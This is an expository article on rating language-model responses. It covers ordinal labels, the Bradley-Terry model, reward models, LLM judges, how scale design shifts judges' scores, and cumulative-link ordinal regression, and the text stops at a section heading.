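# Ordinal rating scales for language model responses: rating categories, ordinal regression and absolute calibration

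## Ratings, preferences and the scores built from them

Developers who train large language models, and companies that choose between them, need to know how good the models' responses to requests (prompts) are. A computer can check the answers to some prompts, but most prompts, such as requests for a letter to a landlord, a summary of a meeting or advice about a rash, have no answer key. Developers therefore collect judgements from people or other language models, mainly as ratings or preferences. A *rating* is a judgement of one response on its own, given as a category, such as good, normal or bad, or as a number, often from 1 to 5. A *preference* is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

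A rater's preference for one response over another does not show whether the responses are good or bad. For example, two responses to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" both give about 84 °C, but only response A explains that air pressure falls with height. A rater choosing from three categories would probably mark both as good, but prefers A when asked which is better. In a second pair, A incorrectly gives 95 °C but correctly explains the effect of air pressure, while B gives 100 °C and says that altitude makes no difference. The rater marks both as bad and still prefers A.

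Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for one answer, a draw, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 of these votes, all on models whose versions stayed fixed, and found that about 17% were "both are bad". If the site had offered only a choice between the two answers, those visitors would have had to name a winner or leave.

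In Chen and colleagues' model of the vote, the visitor perceives quality $q_A$ in one answer and $q_B$ in the other, and has an *acceptance threshold* $t$, the lowest quality they will accept. If both $q_A$ and $q_B$ are below $t$, the visitor rejects both answers. Otherwise the visitor picks the better one. The threshold therefore affects whether the visitor rejects both answers, but not which one they prefer.

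Scores for responses can be right in three ways, and each needs to be checked separately. The *order* is right if better responses score higher. The *distances* are meaningful if a gap of two points represents twice the difference in quality that a gap of one does. The *level* is right if a response with a high score is in fact good. The preference for A in the Mont Blanc example establishes only the order of two responses.

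### Ordinal labels and the trouble with averages

Good, normal and bad are *ordinal labels*, which come from an ordered set whose steps need not be equal in size. The term goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who classified scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by how far their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any renumbering that keeps the order. An interval scale also has equal steps, so its numbers can only be stretched or shifted, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its zero is still a convention, so twenty degrees is not twice as warm as ten.

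Digits make an ordinal scale look like an interval scale, so averaging them seems reasonable in a way that averaging letters would not. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the answers 1 to 5 on a satisfaction question could be relabelled A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, with no loss of information.

Suppose model X produces two normal responses, and model Y produces one bad response and one good one. If bad, normal and good are coded as 1, 2 and 3, both models average 2. If they are coded as 1, 2 and 5, Y averages 3 and X averages 2. If they are coded as 1, 4 and 5, X averages 4 and Y averages 3. All three codings keep the categories in order, but they differ in how large the step from bad to normal is compared with the step from normal to good. Averaging 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the two steps are equal, though the raters gave no information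 about their relative size. The lower step may matter far more for questions about drug doses, where it separates a dangerous answer from a vague one, while the upper step may matter more for birthday poems.

Researchers have long disputed how much harm it does to average ordinal ratings. Stevens held that means on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he saw no good reason to ban them because they often lead to useful results. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales (questionnaire items with ordered answers). Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the labels as evenly spaced numbers. They showed that this can produce false effects, hide real ones, and reverse which of two groups appears to have the higher mean. Averaging over several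 items did not prevent these errors. Defenders reply that the usual tests on means are robust and rarely mislead in real data.

The defenders' case is weaker for a single rating of a single response. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that methods assuming equal steps should not be used on individual items, but still disagree about sums and averages over many related items. Model leaderboards routinely use such methods on individual items anyway, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) complain in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. The average is safe for deciding which of two models did better only when one model, X, has at least as large a share of good ratings as the other, Y, and at least as large a share of ratings that are normal or better. In that case, no order-preserving coding can put Y ahead. When the shares cross, as in the example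 above, the winner depends on the coding, and it is better to use a statistical model that estimates the *cut points*, the places where one category gives way to the next, from the data.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Statistical models of ratings and preferences usually assume a *latent score* behind the labels, an unobserved number for quality. Cut points are positions on the scale of this score. Katoch and colleagues treat ratings and preferences as imperfect measurements of the same latent score, and their method fits both kinds of data together. They also note that a comparison can put A above B but can't show that both are bad, whereas a scale from 1 to 10 can place a response at either extreme.

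For preferences the standard choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the latent scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1 + 0.37)$, or 0.73, so raters should choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 0.73 as scores of −4 and −5, so preferences alone don't determine the absolute level of the scores.

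*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Statisticians often write it as $\pi_A / (\pi_A + \pi_B)$, where each $\pi$ is a positive "strength". Setting $\pi = e^{r}$ turns one form into the other.

The distance between two Bradley-Terry scores measures how reliably raters choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater chooses the higher-scoring response. If two letters are identical except that one has a typo in the first line, nearly every rater will choose the clean one, and the model will place them far apart even though the flaw is trivial.

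Something similar may happen on Chatbot Arena. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) compares predictions from the fitted scores with actual votes and finds that they are inaccurate for closely related models. The scores gave yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Across all pairs of versions of the same model, votes were as lopsided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. These pairs also tied more often than unrelated ones, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. A plausible explanation is that near-copies give near-identical answers, so voters either see no difference or see one difference very clearly. Whatever the reason, the assumption that win rates depend only on the difference in scores is an approximation.

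### Reward models and LLM judges

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, distinguish two uses of the formula. The first is to score language models, as on Chatbot Arena, where each model is a player and gets one score. Data for this use are plentiful. In one published analysis, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The second use is to score individual responses, for which data are very sparse. A typical response appears in a single comparison, and the developer wants scores for new responses that nobody has judged.

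A *reward model* is trained on human or AI judgements to score a response to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which developers add a small linear layer to a language model to convert its final internal state into one number. Each training example contains a prompt, the response the rater chose and the response the rater rejected. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, a loss that is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. For example, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

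That loss uses no ratings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences and warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility. Nothing in the training makes a reward model's score of 7.2 a mark out of ten.

An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, with no special training required. Its ratings look absolute because the prompt asks for, say, a number from 0 to 100, but judges often use fewer values than the scale allows. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100 and used only about 20 distinct values.

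### What each use of a score requires

Ranking models requires only the order of their scores. Adding 10 to every model's score on a leaderboard doesn't change which model is on top. That model may still be unfit for a given job, and its rank doesn't show whether it is.

**Choosing the best of several samples**, or best-of-n, means generating several responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue that any reward model that preserves the true order is good enough for this purpose, even if it badly distorts the distances between responses. The model must preserve the order *within* a prompt, however. In Landesberg's test, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but choosing among four responses by those scores captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random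 ones. Much of the agreement was about which prompts had better responses overall, and the correlation within a prompt was just 0.27. A judge can therefore be somewhat useful for telling a strong set of responses from a weak one but still be poor at picking the best response in a set.

On 7,000 pairs, selection by the judge's direct comparisons captured 61% of the possible gain, compared with 21% for selection by its separate ratings. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which inflate both figures. The separate ratings tied on about 60% of the pairs, compared with about 4% for the direct comparisons. This is a good practical reason to collect preferences despite what they leave out.

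**Training by reinforcement learning** depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as their order. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model orders every pair correctly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the language model is likely to produce. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance means a tenfold higher bound. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between variance and speed.

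Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which behaviour earns the most. Some algorithms remove the constant explicitly. The training method in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), for example, subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the other responses in its group. Three responses that score 8, 7 and 6 end up with 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Scores of −2, −3 and −4 give the same results, so the algorithm reinforces the best of three bad answers as strongly as the best of three good ones. The overall level of the scores does matter when one option has a fixed reward, for instance if declining to answer always earns 0.

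**Filtering data** can require relative or absolute judgments, depending on the filter. Preferences are enough to keep the better response from each pair, but keeping only good responses requires judging the absolute quality of each one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) reports that the creators of HelpSteer2-Preference, a public preference dataset, let annotators mark that neither response was valid and then dropped those samples. Keeping the top tenth of a mixed collection requires ranking responses across prompts, which preferences between responses to the same prompt do not provide.

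**Deciding whether a response is fit to show** requires an absolute score, not just a ranking. Rho and Lee give the example of a customer-service chatbot that should hand the conversation to a human when none of its candidate answers is acceptable. Best-of-n can't do this because it always picks the top-ranked candidate. In their experiments, the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled as the number of samples rose from 1 to 32, presumably because each extra sample increases the chance that the reward model overrates a bad answer.

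A system can filter out poor responses by showing only those whose scores pass an acceptance threshold. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) notes that it is difficult to set a trustworthy threshold for a reward model trained only on preferences, because the scores reflect relative preference and not intrinsic quality. Such scores lack *absolute calibration*, the property that a given score means the same level of quality for every prompt and occasion. A yes-or-no decision requires this property only at the threshold, where the score must mark the same quality for a question about tax as for a request for a limerick. The steps of the scale can be uneven.

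## Choosing the categories and assigning them

A score can represent the same level of quality for every prompt only if raters know what level each category represents. The designer of a rating scale chooses how many categories it has, whether to label them with numbers or words, how to describe them, and whether raters judge a response as a whole or one quality at a time. Each of these choices can change the ratings of the same responses.

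### What the categories mean

"Normal" is the least clear of the labels good, normal and bad. A rater may choose it for a mediocre response, for one that is excellent in one respect and poor in another, or for one they don't know enough to judge. A scale with an even number of categories has no middle, so the rater must choose a side. That suits a yes-or-no decision such as whether to show a response, because the central cut point can also be the acceptance threshold. But undecided raters then choose more or less at random, and the data doesn't show that they were guessing. A separate "can't tell" option gives them an alternative to guessing, whether or not the scale has a middle category.

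LLM judges can overuse the middle of a rating scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) compares their scores with reference scores on a clinical scale and finds that they cluster near the centre. Most errors are therefore only one level off, so the judges look accurate on a measure that allows one-level errors and much less accurate on exact matches. GPT-5 could use the top of the scale, since it gave 26 cases with a reference score of 4 the maximum score of 5.

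The numbers on a scale affect how people interpret it. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, describe a 1991 survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. The negative numbers made the low end seem to mean the opposite of the quality being rated rather than its absence.

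The numbers on a scale also affect how language models rate. Jo and colleagues had five models rate texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on 16 scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and allowed either whole numbers only or fractions too. Changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale. For toxicity, that share was 29% to 40%. The models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the midpoint, which pushed more texts into the most toxic third. Jo and colleagues therefore advise against negative numbers for qualities that run from none to a lot. This advice is harder to apply to response quality, because helpfulness starts at none but a harmful response is worse than no response.

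Raters learn where the cut points are from written descriptions of the categories. For factual questions, a designer could define *bad* as containing an error that would mislead the reader, *normal* as free of such errors but missing something the user asked for, and *good* as correct and complete. A bare "84 °C" is a good answer to the question about Mont Blanc under these definitions, since the user asked only for the temperature. A rater who thinks a good answer should include an explanation can see that this scale doesn't require one. These definitions don't work for a limerick, so the designer must write either vaguer ones or new ones for each kind of prompt. BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark used to test LLM judges, has separate level descriptions for each prompt.

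Example responses can also help define the categories, but they often illustrate only the top one. BiGGen-Bench and a similar benchmark, FLASK, supply one reference answer per prompt, with a score of 5. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested whether the score attached to a reference affects LLM judges, and had to generate its own answers for scores 1 to 4. An example of a 5 shows what deserves full marks, but not where a 3 becomes a 4. Two examples just on either side of that line would be more useful.

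### One overall rating or several

A rater who gives one overall rating decides privately how to weigh accuracy against completeness and tone. Separate ratings for each dimension show why a response did badly, but the designer then needs a rule for combining them.

The usual way to combine scores for several dimensions is to take their mean, so high scores can offset low ones. A response that scores 1 out of 5 for truthfulness, 5 for following instructions and 5 for clarity has a mean of 3.7, which many schemes would count as normal even though the response is false. Using the lowest score instead would rate this response as bad, but would also give an accurate answer a low rating for a dull style. A better rule might treat the dimensions differently, for instance by rating any response with a 1 for truthfulness as bad and using the mean for all other responses.

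*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order in which a prompt lists the criteria has a statistically significant effect on an LLM judge's scores.

### Two ways to label responses good, normal or bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* attaches the labels good, normal and bad to responses for which preferences already exist. Its authors used GPT-4o for general data and human experts for role-play dialogues. The procedure for general data has four steps:

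1. GPT-4o scores each response on several dimensions, such as instruction-following, truthfulness and helpfulness.
2. The researchers average these scores and cut the range of averages into three intervals, one for each label.
3. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, they compare the response with the correct answer and change the label to bad if the response is wrong.
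4. They discard pairs whose labels contradict the preference, such as a normal response preferred to a good one. These made up less than 0.1% of the data.

The averaging in step 2 can hide a serious flaw, as in the example above, and it treats the intervals on GPT-4o's scales as equal. The labels also depend on the cut points, but the paper's description of the procedure doesn't give their values. Jo and colleagues found that changing the scale moves about a fifth of texts into a different third. This suggests that many labels depend on details like these, although their texts were not model responses.

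In Step 3, "bad" means wrong for a mathematics problem, but for an essay it means that GPT-4o's average score was low. A mathematics solution with a sound method and a slip in the last line gets the same label as gibberish, while an essay with an invented quotation may stay "normal" if GPT-4o doesn't detect the invention. The same label therefore marks different levels of quality for different prompts, which is a failure of absolute calibration. The correction can also only lower a label, so a correct solution that GPT-4o underrated keeps its low one.

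Step 4 checks only the order of the labels. If GPT-4o is too lenient and labels a pair good and normal when the right labels are normal and bad, the pair still passes. The low rate of contradictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preferences derive from scores by GPT-4, a model closely related to the judge that assigned the labels. The paper acknowledges that labels for subjective tasks may contain noise, and suggests that this explains the uneven benchmark results of the reward model trained on them.

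For the role-play data, six human experts labelled responses good, normal or bad directly, after considering how consistently the response kept to its character, how well it moved the story along, its language, and how immersive it was. The researchers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it.

The strictness of that rule depends on how many experts label each response, which the paper does not specify. Two experts choosing at random among three labels would agree a third of the time. Among three such experts, at least two would agree 78% of the time. With four or more experts, the rule rejects nothing, because there are only three labels and at least two experts must choose the same one. The rule also doesn't specify what to do when two experts choose good and two choose bad.

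A stricter rule would also have a drawback. Experts disagree most about responses near a cut point, so discarding the responses they disagree on leaves clean labels but few examples near the boundary between good and normal. The paper suggests that future work could instead give an ambiguous response two labels, such as good and normal.

Experts can all agree on a rating and still be wrong about the level. Six keen role-players may share a stricter standard than ordinary users do, and their standard may shift as they work through thousands of dialogues. But direct labels avoid the arbitrary averaging and cutoffs in the GPT-4o procedure, and experts can let a single fatal flaw decide the rating.

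### The grading-scale study

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a numerical scale affects how well LLM judges agree with people. Their measure of agreement was the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater (some are lenient, others strict) and a residual. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the items:

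$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

With $n$ items and $k$ raters, the three variances can be estimated from an analysis of variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{item}} = \frac{M_{\text{item}} - M_{\text{residual}}}{k}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{rater}} = \frac{M_{\text{rater}} - M_{\text{residual}}}{n}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{residual}} = M_{\text{residual}}$$

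Each $M$ is the mean square for that source of variation. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement and describes the reliability of a single rater.

Suppose a person rates four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the scores rise together, but the ICC is 0.77. If the judge is two points too high instead of one, the ICC falls to 0.45. So the measure depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. It also depends on how varied the responses are. If the person's ratings are 2, 3, 2 and 3 and the judge's are 3, 4, 3 and 4, the judge is again one point too high, but the ICC is only 0.40.

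Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six language models each rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks: STS-B (the similarity of two sentences), ToxiGen (toxic text), MoralChoice (moral decisions), TruthfulQA (the truthfulness of answers), SummEval (summaries) and MT-Bench (answers to open-ended requests). The researchers then compared the students' mean score for each item with the models' mean score.

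| Items | ICC on 0–5 | ICC on 0–10 | ICC on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | **0.853** | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | **0.928** |
| MoralChoice | **0.891** | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | **0.862** | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | **0.582** | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | **0.565** | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | **0.570** | 0.470 |

Agreement over all items was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, but the task affected agreement much more than the scale did. The 0–10 scale had the highest agreement only on MT-Bench, the benchmark most like ordinary chatbot use. Each benchmark had 25 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

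On the 0–5 scale, agreement with the students also varied by judge, from 0.816 for GPT-4o to 0.596 for Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023. Mistral agreed best with people on the 0–100 scale, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, though by a very small margin. For five of the six judges, 0–10 was the worst range.

The study compares numerical ranges rather than numbers of categories. Raters could give fractional scores on all three scales, so someone using 0–5 could make distinctions as fine as someone using 0–100. The results therefore don't show that few categories are better than many, and they support 0–5 only modestly.

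The ICC on MT-Bench was low even though the average gap between the models' scores and the students' was 8.5% of the range on the 0–5 scale, smaller than the 10.2% on STS-B. This is probably because the answers were closer together in quality, so small errors lowered the ICC more, as in the last of the four-response examples. The models got the general level about right but were poor at telling the answers apart.

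Li and colleagues also measured agreement within each group. On MT-Bench the ICC was 0.90 for the students and 0.63 for the models, but these figures are for the mean rating of twelve students and of six models. By the standard conversion, they imply about 0.43 for one student and 0.22 for one model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) found similarly modest agreement when 151 people rated responses for traits such as caution and verbosity, with ICCs of 0.18 to 0.43 for single items. One rating per response is therefore likely to be very noisy, whatever the scale.

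### How LLM judges use a scale

LLM judges tend to overuse certain scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had graders mark Thai bar-exam essays in half points. All 15 of the Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it compared with other graders' were either 3.5 or 7.5. The model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem seems to lie in turning a judgement into a number. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that no LLM judge reproduced the distribution of workers' ratings. Most scored too low, some with extra training for the task clustered at 8 and 9, and a Llama model gave nearly everything an 8. A uniformly strict judge can still put responses in the right order, unlike one that gives every response an 8.

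Unused categories also cause problems for statistical models. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. Its ratings contain no information about the boundary between 1 and 2, so a model fitted to them has two cut points instead of four, and these cut points are hard to compare with another judge's.

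Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the responses and criteria fixed and changed only the numerical range, using thirteen ranges in their main comparison. On a 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave its own responses the maximum score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations, though many may have deserved it. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, however, its most common score was 7.0, only 80% of the way up the range, apparently because 7.0 is a round number.

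Results differed between ordinary scales too, not just with scales unlikely to be used, such as 6.2 to 7.2. When Kim and colleagues replaced a 0–5 scale with 0–10, 20% of scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, moved by more than a tenth of the range, compared with only 4.8% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

Telling the judge what earns the maximum score reduced the effect of changing the scale, especially when answers were checkable. For the 6.2–7.2 scale, Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give 7.2 to a fully correct or excellent response. The share of scores that differed from the 0–5 results by more than a tenth of the range fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. The instruction doesn't define what makes an open-ended answer excellent, whereas "fully correct" is a clear standard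 for a mathematics answer. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, detailed criteria barely reduced the effects of changing the scale. Their criteria described which aspects of a text to consider, which may be less useful than tying a particular number to a level of quality.

The order in which the levels are listed also affects the rating. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats rating as a multiple-choice question and finds that judges favour levels in certain positions in the list, and that these positions vary by judge. It proposes repeating the rating with the levels in different orders, so that each level appears equally often in each position.

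Judges don't always repeat their own scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges twice on identical prompts at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the output repeatable. The two scores matched exactly between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. They then reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the results back to the original scale. Agreement with the original scores fell in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. It would have stayed the same if the judges had gone only by the descriptions.

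On SummEval, for example, Gemma 4 31B matched its earlier score 98% of the time on a plain repeat and 81% when the scale was reversed so that 1 was best. GPT-5.4 matched 86% and 82% of the time. Gemma was more repeatable, but its scores depended more on how the scale was numbered. High repeatability can therefore mean that a judge makes the same mistake every time. Because a scale on which 1 is best is unusual, some of the disagreement may come from judges reverting to the usual direction, and the experiment doesn't show that their ordinary scores are wrong. Averaging the scores from both directions reduced the dependence on direction without harming agreement with people, but it required a second run.

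### Few categories or many

The case for many categories is that they produce fewer ties. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three LLM judges score the same 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats. The table gives the range across the three judges for the formats that rate one response at a time. The last column shows how often the response a judge scored highest, with ties broken at random, was also a top response in earlier scores by GPT-4. A response picked at random would be a top response 36% of the time.

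| Format | Chance that two random responses tie | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Resolution grows much more slowly than the number of categories. Judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on the 0–100 scale, and 75% to nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues calculate that this scale had as much resolution as 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for the 1–5 scale.

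One reason to use few categories is that raters can agree on what they mean. A team can write clear definitions of three levels and remember them, but nobody can define the difference between 63 and 64 on a 100-point scale. Small inconsistencies in judgement also change labels less often, because they matter only for responses near a cut point, and a three-level scale has two cut points while a nine-level scale has eight. In the research on human raters that Jo and colleagues reviewed, extra points improved consistency in some studies, but very fine scales reduced it in others.

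Higher agreement on a coarse scale can be misleading. Two raters who choose at random among equally likely categories agree half the time with two categories, a third of the time with three and a fifth of the time with five. Disagreements on a fine scale are also often smaller. Two raters who give a response 6 and 7 out of 9 differ by one point, but if scores from 7 to 9 count as good, one has rated it normal and the other good. Grouping scores into *rating bins* like this hides small disagreements within a bin and magnifies those across a boundary.

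For filtering training data, the number of categories may not matter much. Gondara and colleagues used one judge's scores to select training examples, then trained 66 small models on the resulting datasets and on comparison sets. Selection by score generally beat random selection. No rating format beat another according to more than one of the four judges that evaluated the trained models, even though the examples selected differed largely from format to format. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did slightly worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but the experiment was too small to tell whether such gaps were real. Gondara and colleagues recommend 1–5 or 0–100 over accept-or-reject.

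An LLM judge can use few categories and still produce few ties. Before it writes a score, the judge assigns a probability to each possible score. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that taking only the most likely score discards the other probabilities, and proposes using the probability-weighted average instead. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both get a 4 by the usual method, but their weighted averages are 3.6 and 4.4. The average assumes that the steps between scores are equal, so it is safer for breaking ties than for measuring how much better one response is.

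*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses a prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 9 and defines 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good. The scale stops at 9 partly because language models typically process a single digit as one token, which makes its probability easy to read. The three scores in each level make it possible to rank responses within that level, but the prompt doesn't explain what separates a 7 from an 8, so the size of that step depends on the model.

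## Ordinal regression for ordered labels

*Ordinal regression* is a family of statistical methods that use the order of labels, such as bad, normal and good, and estimate the spacing between them from the data. A team that rates responses this way doesn't have to decide the spacing in advance. The most common method is the *cumulative link model*.

### From a latent score to a label

Suppose a response has a latent score $s$. A rater perceives $s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise from haste, mood or an unusual reading of the prompt. The rater calls the response bad if the perceived score is at or below a cut point $\zeta_1$, normal if it lies between $\zeta_1$ and a higher cut point $\zeta_2$, and good if it is above $\zeta_2$. A scale with $K$ categories has $K-1$ cut points.

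The label is in category $k$ or lower when $s + \varepsilon \le \zeta_k$, which is the same as $\varepsilon \le \zeta_k - s$. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, the probability of this is given by the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{label} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

The probability of one particular category is the difference between two such terms:

$$P(\text{label} = k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{k-1} - s)$$

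The lowest category has no cut point below it and the highest has none above it, so $\zeta_0$ is $-\infty$ and $\zeta_K$ is $+\infty$. With cut points at −1 and 1 and a score of 0.5, the probabilities are:

- bad: $\sigma(-1.5) = 0.182$
- normal: $\sigma(0.5) - \sigma(-1.5) = 0.622 - 0.182 = 0.440$
- good: $1 - \sigma(0.5) = 0.378$

This version is called *ordered logit*. *Ordered probit* assumes normally distributed noise instead, and replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) traces ordered probit to the political scientists McKelvey and Zavoina, who developed it in 1975 to study votes in Congress on the 1965 Medicare bill. Logistic noise is more spread out than standard normal noise, so probit scores and cut points are smaller. Dividing the numbers in the example by 1.7 and using Φ gives probabilities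 of 0.189, 0.427 and 0.384, almost the same as before.

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores and cut points that make the observed labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the *negative log-likelihood*, which for a response with label $y$ is

$$-\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_y - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{y-1} - s)\big]$$

In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the rater chose normal, 0.97 if good and 1.70 if bad. The score $s$ can be a separate number for each response or system, a weighted sum of features such as length and topic, or the output of a neural network.

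The cut points can show how uneven the steps of a scale are. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, fitted an ordered probit to 829 Americans' answers on whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The options were "definitely not", "probably not", "probably" and "definitely". The estimated cut points were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57, so "probably" covered a range of opinion about twice as wide as "probably not", a difference that coding the answers 1 to 4 would have hidden.

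### What the data leave undetermined

Adding 2 to the score and both cut points in the first example gives a score of 2.5 and cut points at 1 and 3. The probability of bad is then $\sigma(1 - 2.5)$, which is still $\sigma(-1.5)$, and the other two probabilities don't change either. The two versions fit any data equally well, so the analyst must fix the zero point by convention. Some analysts fix one cut point at 0. Others, including Bürkner and Vuorre, leave out the constant term in the score formula, which sets the score of a chosen reference group to 0.

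The unit of the score is also a convention. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which discusses using ordered probit to predict people's ratings of text, points out that doubling the scores, the cut points and the spread of the noise leaves every probability unchanged. The usual solution is to fix the spread of the noise, as the formulas above do. Scores are then measured relative to the inconsistency among raters. If clearer instructions halved that inconsistency, the same responses would get scores twice as far apart, although their quality hadn't changed.

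Even with the noise fixed, training may not settle on a unit, because the scores and cut points can keep growing. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the cumulative link model to graded preferences between pairs of responses. They prove that if a reward model places every training example between the correct cut points, multiplying all its scores and cut points by any number above 1 lowers the loss further. The same happens with ratings. For example, a response labelled normal with a score of 0 has a loss of 0.77 when the cut points are −1 and 1, but 0.0001 when they are −10 and 10. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent unlimited growth by adding a penalty on large cut points, so the strength of the penalty partly determines the unit.

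A score's position relative to the cut points does not depend on the choice of zero. A response that scores 0.5 below the cut point for good has a 0.378 chance of being rated good, whether the score and cut point are 0.5 and 1 or 2.5 and 3. Ratings can therefore provide information about a response's level relative to the raters' categories. This information is reliable only to the extent that the categories are stable, and cut points can vary by rater.

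### Proportional odds

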